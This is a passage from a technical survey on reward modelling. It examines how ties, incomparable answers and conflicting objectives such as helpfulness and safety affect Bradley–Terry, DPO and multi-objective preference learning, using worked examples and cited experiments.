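Both tie models predict many ties between A⁺ and B, which is an improvement, but they still score A⁺ clearly above B, and further training uses only the score. When ν = 1, Davidson's separate tie outcome only changes the scale of the scores, which are exactly twice those from half-and-half labels. The chance of a win is then σ(m/2)² and the chance of a tie is 2σ(m/2)σ(−m/2), as if two independent Bradley–Terry judges had each voted with half the margin and a split vote counted as a tie. Apart from a constant, the loss is therefore twice the half-and-half loss at half the margin.

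If the developer can also adjust the threshold θ, the three labels no longer contradict each other. With θ = 20 and scores of 15 for A⁺, 0 for B and −15 for A, B is within the threshold of both other answers, so ties are almost certain, while A⁺ leads A by 30 and almost always wins. A large ν has the same effect in Davidson's model. But the model then places B midway between A and A⁺ and treats the differences as too small for the judge to notice. Further training, which has no threshold, would favour A⁺ over B because of its 15-point lead.

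Adding one more answer can show that this explanation is wrong. If the judge reliably prefers a still clearer answer, A⁺⁺, to A⁺ but does not rank A⁺⁺ against B either, then no value of θ fits her labels, and neither does any semiorder.

### How half-wins shrink a margin

Even when judges really see a tie, the two ways of recording it can give different scores. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculate the difference in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. They assume that the Rao–Kupper model is true, that the annotation form offers no tie option, and that annotators who see a tie choose each answer with equal probability. Each tie then counts, on average, as half a win for each answer, so the result also applies to half-and-half labels.

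The derivation is short. Over a common denominator, a win for y₁, a tie and a win for y₂ occur in the proportions

1 + θe^m : θ² − 1 : 1 + θe^(−m)

Giving half of the ties to each side makes the odds of choosing y₁

(1 + θ² + 2θe^m) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−m))

The Bradley–Terry model sets its margin m̂ to the logarithm of these odds. Taking out a factor of e^m gives the formula of Liu, Ge and Zhu:

m̂ = m + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−m)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−m))]

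The added term always has the opposite sign to m, so the learned margin is too small, but the order never reverses. They prove that the error is at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 for θ = 3. At that θ, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.77 and a true margin of 5 becomes 4.50, so close pairs lose the largest share of their margin.

The limit depends on the Rao–Kupper model and on random tie-breaking. If Davidson's model with ν = 1 is true instead, counting ties as half-wins halves every margin, so the error has no upper limit. If annotators who see a tie tend to pick the longer answer, the learned margin can be too large or have the wrong sign.

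Liu, Ge and Zhu propose correcting ordinary datasets by solving the formula for m during training. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a large set of forced choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, the correction with θ = 5 raised a small model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained the same way beat its uncorrected counterpart in 55.8% of decided contests according to one AI judge and 53.7% according to another. But in a simulation with known scores, ignoring ties increased the average error in the margins by only 0.02 to 0.04.

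If the near-even votes come from incomparability, the correction makes the estimate worse. In the previous section, the judge with a random weight chose A⁺ over B 55.6% of the time, a margin of 0.22. With θ = 5, the correction treats many of those choices as coin flips between equal answers and raises the estimated margin to 0.40. At β = 0.1 with a neutral reference model, the ideal split between A⁺ and B moves from 90–10 to 98–2, although the judge has no preference between them.

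### Training language models on tied pairs

Developers often drop close pairs before running DPO. Chen and colleagues note that the teams behind Llama 3 and Qwen2 kept only pairs with a clear winner. They built datasets of clear and tied pairs for translation and summarisation to find out what happens when close pairs are kept.

For translation, a language model produced many translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored each one against a human translation. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations became a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores became a tied pair. For ordinary DPO, the higher-scoring translation in a tied pair still counted as the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English.

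The summarisation data consisted of human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with no quality scores. The team therefore trained a model on all the comparisons with DPO and, for each post, treated the pair with the smallest learned margin as tied. About 15% of the pairs became ties this way. Because the ties were based on a scalar score, a pair on which helpfulness and accuracy conflict would count as a tie only if its two summaries happened to score about the same.

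Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance on all three tasks at nearly every distance from the reference model, and the best-performing systems had all trained on clear pairs alone. When the team replaced the Bradley–Terry model with Rao–Kupper or Davidson and labelled the tied pairs as ties, the trained models did about as well as those trained without ties and stayed closer to the reference model.

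Tied pairs had this conservative effect even under ordinary DPO. Chen and colleagues explain it with the odds formula for the ideal trained model, which leaves the reference odds unchanged when people would choose each answer half the time. Each tied pair therefore slightly encourages the model to keep the reference odds. The effect was strongest in translation, where half of the pairs were ties.

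The learned margins confirm that training with ties also affected clear pairs. On held-out Chinese–English pairs at β = 0.1, the average margin for clear pairs was 8.2 after training without ties, 4.6 with Davidson's model and 2.9 with Rao–Kupper's. For tied pairs, the average was near zero in every case, but the standard deviation was 13.2 after training without ties, 2.0 with Davidson's model and 1.3 with Rao–Kupper's. The model trained without ties therefore predicted a near-certain preference, in one direction or the other, between translations of almost equal quality.

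It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the third outcome. Chen and colleagues compared their tie models with DPO on pairs that named a winner, but not with DPO on half-and-half labels. They set ν = 1 throughout. At that value, Davidson's model has the same optimum as half-and-half labels with β half as large, because a DPO margin is proportional to β. The gain may therefore come simply from no longer naming a winner. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds another model with a third outcome, extending Bradley–Terry to handle noisy labels and frequent ties.

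These experiments are good evidence about pairs that are close on a single scale such as BLEURT. They do not settle what happens when one answer is much more helpful and the other much safer. Keeping the reference model's odds for such a pair is a modest and perhaps attractive policy, since it avoids adding a preference the judge did not express. But a tie label also affects other pairs through the shared score, which is how the invented preferences arise in the sleeping-pill example.

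For the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, the team added a translation experiment that comes closer to testing conflicting objectives. According to Chen and colleagues' presentation, its tied pairs were translations that different metrics ranked in opposite orders, and the tie models scored higher on every metric than ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs. But all the metrics are meant to measure translation quality, so their disagreement may be mostly measurement error, whereas a helpfulness score and a safety score disagree because they measure different things. Another new experiment used school mathematics problems and treated two answers as tied when all eight sampled answers were correct. A tie is clearly the right label in that case, and training on ties helped the model keep answering correctly.

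No human judge declared a tie in either team's main experiments. Chen and colleagues found no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were "equally good", allowing only yes or no. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. A pair of incomparable answers should get a "no", and the dataset then treats it as a clear preference.

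### What people mean by a draw

Chatbot arenas have collected human ties on a large scale. Chatbot Arena records a draw as one win and one loss for each model. This is the half-and-half label again, and it pulls the two models' ratings together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether draws should be treated this way. It used three datasets with about 160,000 contests in total, roughly 30–40% of them draws, and replayed the contests in order, predicting each outcome from the ratings so far.

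Leaving draws out of the ratings improved predictions for each of four rating systems, by an average of between 0.5% and 3.0% in relative terms, even though the outcomes to predict still included draws. Leaving out the same number of contests at random had almost no effect, so the gain did not come from using less data.

Draws also depended little on how close the two models' ratings were, and were slightly rarer only in the tenth of contests with the widest gaps. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that a draw is more informative about the question than about the models.

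This finding is about ratings of models, whereas a reward model scores individual answers. If two chatbots of very different ability both correctly name the capital of France, their answers should get equal scores, even though the chatbots' ratings should still differ. A half-and-half label may therefore be exactly right for answers to easy factual questions.

The pattern is also evidence against interpreting most arena draws as incomparability. Conflicts between values should be more common on subjective questions, but the most subjective questions produced fewer draws than average. Voters may have had strong tastes on these questions, or they may have picked a winner even when torn because the ballot had no option for answers they could not compare.

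Some ballots offer a separate vote for two bad answers, and analysts often merge it with ties. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) does so when it compares human votes with those of GPT-4.1, which put only 4.25% of single-turn questions in the combined category. Merging discards information, because a voter who chooses "both bad" is judging each answer against some standard rather than comparing the two. Two bad answers can be equally bad, or one can be useless and the other dangerous. Even if the votes were kept separate, a Bradley–Terry score could not record that judgment, since only the differences between scores are meaningful.

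## Discarding incomparable pairs

A developer can avoid both an arbitrary winner and a false tie by leaving the pair out. If the sleeping-pill judge declines to compare B with A or A⁺, her one remaining label ranks A⁺ above A. That label is true, whereas forced choices and ties can add claims she never made. But a reward model still gives B a score, and further training uses it. With no labels for B, something other than the judge's preferences has to determine that score.

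### Which pairs developers drop

Dropping close pairs was already common in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a scale with four strengths of preference. Meta ran DPO only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better", the two strongest grades, and discarded pairs of similar responses. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2 avoided close pairs that same year by sampling several answers to each prompt and keeping the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. A conflicting pair passes this filter whenever the reward model scores its two answers far apart.

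Few developers publish their filtering rules, so the more recent evidence comes mostly from open datasets and benchmarks. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 22% of pairs had an average grade that rounded to zero. The team dropped these pairs because such low-confidence labels might add noise, which left 7,118 pairs. Its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, follows the same rule. Wang and colleagues also filtered out pairs with large disagreements, which they explain may mean that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. The filter removes pairs in both cases, although a second look could fix only the latter problem.

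The number of near-zero grades can also depend on who hires the annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, grades cluster around "better" in one direction or the other in the general, science and code parts, but around zero in the multilingual part. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators. Wang and colleagues suspect that the company that supplied the others may have trained them to give firmer judgments, although easier prompts could also explain the difference. Either way, dropping the zeros removes more of the multilingual data than of the rest.

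Some discarded pairs are real ties. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) ranks answers to legal questions by four criteria in strict order: whether the model was right to answer at all, whether the source text supports the answer, whether the answer is correct, and whether it is complete. The first criterion on which two answers differ decides the pair. If the source text does not contain the answer, only the first criterion counts. This rule left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. The discarded pairs, about two-thirds of the total, were tied on every criterion that applied, because the strict order settles any conflict between criteria.

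The opposite case appears in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge long research reports. Annotators ranked the reports independently and discussed any inconsistencies. The benchmark discarded items on which they still disagreed, on the grounds that each report might have "unique advantages without a clear winner", which is close to a definition of incomparability. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark covering text, images, audio and video, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on a preferred output. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered annotators the grade "about the same", but tested models only on pairs graded "much better", because repeated judgments of "slightly better" pairs were too inconsistent.

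These three projects removed the pairs from test data. The choice is reasonable because a benchmark needs a right answer for each item. But a reward model can then score well however it treats pairs that people cannot rank, so any harm from discarding such pairs in training is unlikely to show up in the results.

Drago and colleagues describe discarding incomparable pairs as a common workaround, justified by attributing the missing preference to the judge's irrationality. Developers usually justify it more modestly, saying that the labels are noisy or that training works better without them. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), for example, researchers trained reward models on scientists' ratings of hypotheses and left out ties after finding that this raised accuracy. They measured accuracy by agreement with human preferences, so the result does little to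 show how the models score hypotheses that people consider equal.

The gain is not universal. *RENEW* (2026), which learns simulations of an environment from preferences, compared dropping ties with labelling them half-and-half. A tie meant that two predictions had exactly the same error. Including ties reduced the final error of a simple baseline on the puzzle game Sokoban from 0.115 to 0.086, but slightly increased the error of RENEW itself, from 0.078 to 0.085. The uncertainty ranges overlapped in both cases, and the other two environments showed little difference. The paper kept dropping ties but concluded that its method was not sensitive to the choice. Christiano and colleagues, whose protocol discarded pairs that a contractor could not compare, likewise found ties informative as long as they were not too common.

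*EditReward* (2025), which trains a reward model for edited images, keeps such pairs because the objectives conflict. It argues that when two images tie overall, often one follows the instruction better and the other looks better. It turns each such tie into two training examples with opposite winners, and reports smoother training and more consistent gains on validation data. With a single Bradley–Terry score, however, the two examples amount to a half-and-half label, which doesn't record which image was better at what.

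### One surviving preference

Suppose first that only A⁺ over A is left and each answer has its own free score. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of A⁺ and A, so training pushes these two apart and never moves B. B ends up between them if all scores start at zero, but stays at its random starting value if scores are initialized randomly. A penalty on large scores pulls B to zero and places A⁺ and A at equal distances on either side, which gives the order A⁺, B, A, the same as recording ties. That order implies three preferences, but the judge expressed only A⁺ over A.

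Pukdee and colleagues study this problem in general and prove an upper limit on the error in the learned margins. The limit is inversely proportional to *connectivity*, a measure of how well the comparisons in the dataset link the answers the model will later have to rank. When each answer has its own score, one can draw the answers as points and join each pair that someone has compared. Connectivity is zero if the points form separate groups with no lines between them. Here no line joins B to any other answer, so the theorem sets no limit on the error in B's score.

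They also measured connectivity in real data. For each of four datasets, they trained a simple score on 10,000 pairs. They tested every score on the same held-out pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Connectivity is in units of one ten-thousandth.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
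| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but does better than the two safety-related datasets, whose comparisons link the test answers poorly. UltraFeedback, which has the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, does best. The four datasets differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it points to a risk in filtering. Removing close pairs leaves comparisons that are easier to learn, but it can also remove the links between different kinds of answer. Conflicting pairs are often such links, since they compare a helpful answer with a safe one.

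Real reward models compute scores from features that answers share, rather than fitting each answer's score separately, so training on A⁺ and A also changes B's score. Suppose the score is a times helpfulness plus b times safety, and both weights start at zero. A⁺ and A differ only in helpfulness, so training increases a and leaves b at zero. The model then ranks A above B because A is more helpful and safety has no weight.

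The model also assigns a higher probability to this invented preference for A over B than to the real preference for A⁺ over A. A⁺ leads A by half a point of helpfulness, while A leads B by two points, so the second margin is always four times the first. When the model gives A⁺ a 90% chance of beating A, it gives A a 99.98% chance of beating B.

If the judge reports a preference only when one answer dominates the other, any positive weights a and b rank every surviving pair correctly. The labels therefore contain no information about how much safety is worth, and collecting more of them does not help. Training still settles on an exchange rate, but the rate depends on the mix of surviving pairs. Suppose 90 of 100 surviving pairs differ by half a point of helpfulness and 10 by half a point of safety, and the loss includes a small penalty that keeps the weights finite (0.005(a² + b²), added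 to the average loss). The best fit is a = 4.43 and b = 1.57, which makes a point of safety worth 0.35 points of helpfulness. With 10 helpfulness pairs and 90 safety pairs, a point of safety is worth 2.8 points of helpfulness. The judge is the same in both cases, and both values lie outside the range from 0.5 to 2 that she considers reasonable in the earlier example.

A judge with that range still ranks some conflicting pairs, and discarding the pairs she refuses to rank keeps those labels. She prefers a version of A with a helpfulness of 5.5 to B, which is correct at any weight on safety below 2.25. She prefers B to a version of A with a helpfulness of 1.8, which is correct at any weight above 0.4. These two labels confine the learned weight to values between 0.4 and 2.25, and labels on closer pairs would narrow the interval to her actual range, but no further. So discarding refusals preserves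 the limits of what she accepts if the dataset contains conflicting pairs just outside those limits. She is most likely to grade pairs near a limit as only "slightly better", so a developer who also drops slight preferences, as Meta did, may lose those pairs.

Discarding can also waste annotators' time when an algorithm chooses the questions. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and asked contractors about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. If nobody can rank B, its score stays undetermined, so the predictions will probably keep varying for pairs that include B. The algorithm then selects more of these pairs, contractors decline to compare them, and their refusals are discarded. Recording the refusals could stop this cycle, because the algorithm could use them to predict which questions are unlikely to produce a ranking.

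### How discarding changes a margin

Discarding also affects pairs that only some annotators rank. If 100 people see a pair and 40 decline to choose, the reward model learns only from the other 60, who may not be typical.

A simple formula gives the size of the error. Let m be the true margin, meaning the log odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ if everyone had to choose. When annotators may decline, let s₁ be the share of the choices for y₁ that they still report, and s₂ the same share for y₂. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the remaining labels then learns the margin

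m̂ = m + log(s₁/s₂)

Discarding is harmless if people are equally likely to withhold either choice. Otherwise it favours the answer whose supporters report their choice more often.

The two tie models from the previous section differ in the share of wins each answer keeps. In the Rao–Kupper model with a true margin of 1 and θ = 3, the chance that y₁ wins falls from 73% to 48%, and the chance that y₂ wins falls from 27% to 11%. So y₁ keeps 65% of its wins and y₂ only 41%, because y₂ wins only when noise outweighs its real disadvantage, and usually not by enough to cross the judge's threshold for naming a winner. The learned margin is 1 + log(0.65/0.41), or 1.47. In Davidson's model with ν = 1, both answers keep 53% of their wins, and the learned margin is exactly 1.

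The table compares discarding ties with counting them as half a win for each answer. The half-win values under the Rao–Kupper model follow from Liu and colleagues' formula in the previous section.

| How ties arise | True margin | Margin learned if ties are discarded | Margin learned from half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | 5 | 6.08 | 4.50 |
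| Davidson, ν = 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 5 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

Davidson's model preserves the Bradley–Terry margin because the margin depends only on the ratio of the two answers' wins, and under Luce's choice axiom, ties reduce both answers' wins by the same proportion. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer adds the same amount to both sides, which always moves the odds closer to even.

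So neither rule is always better. Counting ties as half-wins is more accurate under the Rao–Kupper model with these values, while discarding them is exact under Davidson's. A developer would need to know how annotators decide when to report a tie, and the labels left after discarding contain little evidence of that. Suppose the Rao–Kupper model is true, y₁ leads y₂ by 1, and y₂ leads y₃ by 1. After discarding, the log odds are 1.47 for each of these pairs and 2.80 for y₁ over y₃. Exact Bradley–Terry data would give 2.94 for the last, and detecting such a small gap would take a very large dataset.

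This kind of error does limited damage if it affects all pairs equally. Under the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3, discarding multiplies the margins of close pairs by about 1.5, which a developer can offset by raising the penalty β. Discarding also leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

The ranking of answers can change if annotators are more willing to report one kind of preference than another. Suppose annotators would split evenly between A, the more helpful answer, and B, the safer one, if they had to choose, but those who lean towards B report it 80% of the time and those who lean towards A report it 40% of the time. Among the remaining labels, B wins two to one. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the ideal trained model gives B 1,024 times as often as A. Counting each refusal to choose as half a win for each answer only reduces B's majority from 67% to 60%.

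If a judge truly cannot rank two answers, there is no true margin to distort, and the formula's starting odds reflect only how she picks when forced. The formula matters for pairs that one annotator can rank and another cannot, or that the same person can rank only on some days.

Filters that require agreement have a stronger effect than either tie model. Suppose three people judge each pair independently and the developer keeps a pair only if they all agree, recording one label. For a true margin of 1, all three favour y₁ with probability 0.731³ and y₂ with probability 0.269³. The odds are the cube of the original odds, so the learned margin is 3. A pair on which people split 73–27 enters the dataset as if they split 95–5. A simple majority vote of three, with nothing discarded, already raises the margin to 1.53. A larger margin is useful if dissenting votes are mistakes, but it exaggerates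 the preference if they express a different view of the trade-off.

Filtering can also change which questions remain in the dataset. In a different part of Llama 3's training, Meta kept only example code that earlier versions of the model had rated perfect for both correctness and style. Benchmark performance fell at first, mainly because the filter disproportionately removed difficult prompts. Meta recovered by revising answers to the most difficult prompts until they passed the filter. These were single examples for the model to imitate, but filtering comparisons carries the same risk if annotators find it hardest to choose between answers to sensitive questions, such as how to stop taking a sleeping pill.

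### When more conflict makes training worse

Two studies tested removing conflicting pairs, and their results seem to contradict each other. In both, each pair can have a separate label for each objective, so a developer can identify conflicts without asking anyone for an overall preference.

The first is by Li and colleagues, who propose a method called SIPO. They sampled equal-sized training sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs were conflicting. They then trained language models for different weightings of two objectives and plotted how well each model did on both. The best achievable combinations form a *Pareto front*, where doing better on one objective means doing worse on the other.

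As the share of conflicting pairs rose, the front moved down. This happened for helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails and for correctness and verbosity in HelpSteer, with two training methods, DPO soups and MODPO. DPO soups trains one model per objective and averages their parameters, while MODPO adds the weighted differences in reward from the other objectives to the DPO loss. The team tested a second starting model in one combination and found the same pattern. With 90% conflicts, models from DPO soups did little better than the model before preference training.

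Li and colleagues explain the effect with the simplest method, which adds the two DPO losses together. If one objective favours y₁ and the other y₂, and their weights are v and 1 − v, the loss for a margin of m is

−v log σ(m) − (1 − v) log σ(−m)

They describe the two losses as opposites that pull the model in contradictory directions. These pulls balance only at the margin m = log(v/(1 − v)), which is 0.85 for v = 0.7 and zero for equal weights. A conflicting pair with equal weights therefore acts exactly like a half-and-half tie label, so it still teaches the model to score the two answers equally. A pair on which the objectives agree always pushes the margin further in one direction.

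In the experiment, removing conflicts also gave a developer less control over the balance between the objectives, because changing the weights made less difference to the trained models. Li and colleagues suggest that the filtered data are less varied and prevent the model from doing very well on a single objective. They also reject discarding because more than half of the pairs in BeaverTails conflict, so it would remove too much data.

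Their alternative is to write a better answer. If a and b each win on one objective, SIPO looks for a third answer, c, that beats both on every objective. It does so in four steps:

1. Train one language model per objective with DPO, then sample new answers from mixtures of these models with different weights.
2. Have the models review each new answer from the point of view of every objective and revise it.
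3. Keep an answer only if the trained models' implicit rewards place it above both a and b on every objective and on every weighted mixture. If several qualify, take the one with the highest average.
4. Train again with DPO on the pairs c over a and c over b.

On BeaverTails, the method improved the average helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the average harmlessness reward by 3.0 over the baselines.

In the sleeping-pill example, c might be an answer that gives the full schedule and also explains the dangers of withdrawal. The judge can prefer it to both A⁺ and B without deciding how much safety is worth, so the new labels are true and a linear score fitted to them gives weight to both objectives. The labels still do not determine how A⁺ compares with B, but this matters less once the chatbot has a better answer. The method fails when no such answer exists, as when someone asks for a senator's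 home address and the chatbot must either give it or withhold it. The filter also relies on the models' own estimates of reward, so SIPO may select answers that only appear better on every objective.

### When removing conflict makes training worse

The second study, *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, from November 2026, introduces OGC-DPO, a method that chooses which labels to collect. In each of six rounds, the language model produces 3,000 candidate pairs, and the algorithm selects 300 labels to collect. Each label covers one pair on one objective, so a pair of answers might get a label for safety but not for helpfulness.

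After a random first round, the algorithm prioritises the labels expected to change the model most. Let q be the model's current probability of favouring the first answer, and p the estimated probability that a given objective favours it. A label's priority is the gap between q and p, multiplied by a measure of how much the resulting update would differ from earlier ones for that objective. This favours conflicting pairs. Both gaps can shrink to zero when two objectives agree, but if helpfulness favours the first answer with probability 0.9 and safety with probability 0.1, every value of q is at least 0.4 away from one of them.

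Conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the pairs the algorithm chose on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% on UltraFeedback and 58–80% on HelpSteer, depending on the round. The HelpSteer figure is far above the 17.94% that Li and colleagues counted with the same number of objectives. This is probably partly due to the algorithm's priorities in choosing pairs and partly because the labels came from reward models. Their scores for two answers are almost never equal, so even a trivial difference in the opposite direction counts as a conflict.

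The team then repeated the training without conflicting pairs, using the same budget for other pairs. Average reward fell in all nine combinations of three language models and three datasets. The drop was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, and smaller but consistent on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. If exclusion had no effect and the nine results were independent, the chance of all nine falling would be 1 in 512. The results are not fully independent, because they share models and datasets. The reward models that supplied the labels also measured the results.

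Examples in the paper suggest why some conflicts are worth keeping. When asked how to make a phishing website more effective, one trained model refused but offered advice on collecting data legally, while another only refused. The first answer scored 16.87 points higher on helpfulness and 6.19 points lower on harmlessness. Labeling the more helpful answer as better teaches the model to offer a safe alternative. Two near-identical refusals to give a senator's address also differed by 0.25 points on helpfulness and 2.69 points in the other direction on harmlessness. A filter that removes all conflicts would discard both pairs, even though the second conflict reflects only a difference in wording.

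### Whether the two results disagree

Both teams replaced conflicting pairs with others and kept the amount of data fixed, so the difference does not come from one of them training on less data. Four other differences could explain it.

The first is the choice of pairs. Li and colleagues sampled conflicts at random, so their sets would have included uninformative ones, whereas OGC-DPO selected the conflicts predicted to be most informative for the model. When the ablation excluded these conflicts, the labels went to pairs that the algorithm had ranked lower. The ablation therefore shows that the top-ranked conflicts are better than the pairs that replaced them, which is compatible with the average conflict being worse than the average agreement.

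The labels also differ. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, every conflicting pair came with both opposing labels. OGC-DPO might acquire only one of them, leaving no opposing label for that pair in training. When the objectives conflicted during training, OGC-DPO combined their gradients with a method designed for such conflicts.

Li and colleagues used answers from a fixed dataset, while OGC-DPO compared new answers from the model being trained, so its labels addressed the model's current mistakes.

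Finally, the teams measured different things. Li and colleagues looked at the whole front, while OGC-DPO trained one model with equal weights and reported its average reward. Their findings overlap only in showing that removing conflicts has a drawback, either less control over the balance or a lower average reward.

The most plausible reading is that a conflicting pair is useful when the model can learn from its labels how to improve one objective without making the other much worse, and harmful when the labels mostly cancel out. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by repeating Li and colleagues' experiment with informative and uninformative conflicts in separate training sets. Neither team measured the effect of deleting conflicting pairs without replacing them, which is what developers usually do when they discard data that annotators have already labeled.

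Both results also concern conflict, which is more common than incomparability. Filtering out conflicts would remove the choice between giving a senator's home address and refusing, although most judges would rank that pair immediately. A developer who discards only the pairs that a judge declines to rank would keep it, along with its evidence about how much helpfulness people will give up for safety. But this developer would have no labels for each objective to use in place of the discarded comparisons, because the judge only declined to rank those pairs.

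## Keeping incomparability as a label and learning several utilities

A judge's refusal to compare two options shows where the judge's objectives conflict, so discarding it loses information. In 2026, Drago and colleagues designed a method that learns from these refusals. The judge compares two options and gives one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Contractors in the 2017 protocol had much the same four answers, but the researchers left the fourth out of the database. The 2026 algorithm fits all four labels and gives each option a vector utility, with one number per objective, instead of a single score.

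In the paper, the options are trajectories, which record what an agent did over a fixed number of steps. The mathematics needs only a list of features for each option, so it also applies to comparing two chatbot answers. The paper assumes that the judge has a utility for each objective, looks only at the differences between the two options, and gives each label with a probability that depends on those differences. The learner must recover both the utilities and the rule that turns differences into labels.

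### What a model of the judge must do

Write δ for the list of differences, the first option's utilities minus the second's. Drago and colleagues set four requirements for any model of the judge:

- If the first option is far better on every objective by the same amount, "first better" must be the most probable label.
- If it is far worse on every objective by the same amount, "second better" must be.
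- If the differences all shrink to zero, "equally good" must be.
- If the differences are large and equal in size but some favour each option, "incomparable" must be.

The requirements apply only to the most probable label, so the judge may still make mistakes. They also don't cover lopsided cases, so a model may predict either a preference or a refusal when one option is much more helpful and a little less safe.

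Two further conditions are desirable. Swapping the order of the options should swap the two preference labels and change nothing else. When one option dominates the other, a preference for the dominant option should be more probable than incomparability, but it need not be more probable than "equally good", because a judge may reasonably overlook a tiny advantage.

### Why the loss cannot be convex

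A function is convex if it is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex loss is also its global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will find it. The loss for fitting a Bradley–Terry score is convex when the score is a weighted sum of features. But Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the four requirements has a loss that is convex in the differences for every label.

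The paper grew out of Bianconi's master's thesis, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, which has an earlier version of the argument that is easier to picture. Bianconi required incomparability to be certain when the conflict is infinite and impossible when the options are equal. The loss for an "incomparable" label is then infinite where the options are equal and falls to zero on both sides as the conflict grows, so it is shaped like a peak and is not convex.

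The later proof reaches the same conclusion from the weaker requirements. It uses differences on the line (x, −x), where one option gains on one objective exactly what it loses on the other.

1. At both ends of the line, incomparability must be the most probable of four labels, so its probability levels off above ¼. A convex function that levels off at both ends of a line must be flat. The probability of incomparability is therefore the same value p all along the line.
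2. In the middle, "equally good" must be more probable than incomparability, so p is below ½.
3. The probability of "equally good" must fall to zero at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at one end, convexity would make that its highest value on the line. But that value has to be below p, while the value in the middle has to be above p.
4. The two preference labels therefore share 1 − p at each end. Each must stay below p, so each keeps more than 1 − 2p, which is above zero. Their losses level off too, so their probabilities are also constant.
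5. With three constant probabilities, the fourth is constant as well. "Equally good" has probability zero at the ends and so also in the middle, where it was supposed to be the most probable label.

Learning from "incomparable" labels is difficult in practice because each label has two possible explanations. The first option may be better on helpfulness and worse on safety, or the reverse. An algorithm that starts with no differences between the options' utilities has to move towards one explanation for each pair, and a bad combination of early moves over many pairs can leave it at a local minimum that is not the global one.

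For two objectives, the fitting problem becomes convex once it is decided, for each incomparable pair, which option is better on which objective. The paper's algorithm can therefore try every consistent set of decisions and keep the best fit. With 100 incomparable pairs and two features, this requires solving at most 100 convex problems. But the limit grows steeply with the number of features, and is about 10⁴⁸ for 1,000 incomparable pairs and 25 features. No similar procedure is known for three objectives.

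Losing convexity matters most for small models with fixed features. A neural network's training loss is not convex in its parameters even under the Bradley–Terry model, and developers train such networks anyway.

### Four scores and one measure of conflict

The paper's own model, the *multi-objective Bradley–Terry model*, gives each label a score that depends on two quantities. One is S, the sum of the differences, which is how far the first option leads in aggregate utility. The other is D, the spread of the differences, which is the square root of the sum of their squared distances from their mean. With two objectives, D is the gap between the two differences divided by √2. The scores are

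first better: S/2

second better: −S/2

equally good: t

incomparable: γ × D + b

and the probability of a label is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same expression over all four labels. The constants t and b describe how readily the judge reports ties and incomparability, and γ is the conflict parameter. The four requirements hold when t is above zero, b is zero or below, and γ exceeds a minimum that depends on the number of objectives.

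D distinguishes two pairs of sleeping-pill answers that have the same S. A⁺ is half a point more helpful than A. It is 2.5 points more helpful than B but 2 points less safe. S is 0.5 for both pairs, so a single score equal to the aggregate utility would treat them alike. But D is 0.35 for A⁺ and A, and 3.18 for A⁺ and B. With γ = 0.5 and b = 0, incomparability is slightly less probable than a preference for A⁺ in the first pair and 3.8 times as probable in the second.

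With a single objective there is no spread, so D is zero and the incomparability score is the constant b. As b goes to minus infinity, the incomparability label disappears and the model becomes Davidson's model of ties. Also removing "equally good" in the same way gives the Bradley–Terry model.

The conflict parameter has a plain meaning that connects it to the judge's range of weights. Suppose an option gains g on one objective and loses l on the other, both large. Preference and incomparability are equally probable when

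(g − l)/2 = γ × (g + l)/√2

At γ = 0.236, this happens when the loss is half the gain. A judge who accepts any weight on safety from 0.5 to 2 has the same threshold. At γ = 0.5, the judge hesitates once the loss exceeds 17% of the gain, which corresponds to weights from 0.17 to 5.8. As γ approaches 0.707, almost any loss makes the judge hesitate, and as γ approaches zero, the judge comes close to using one fixed exchange rate. Rescaling one objective lets the model fit ranges that are not centred on equal weights.

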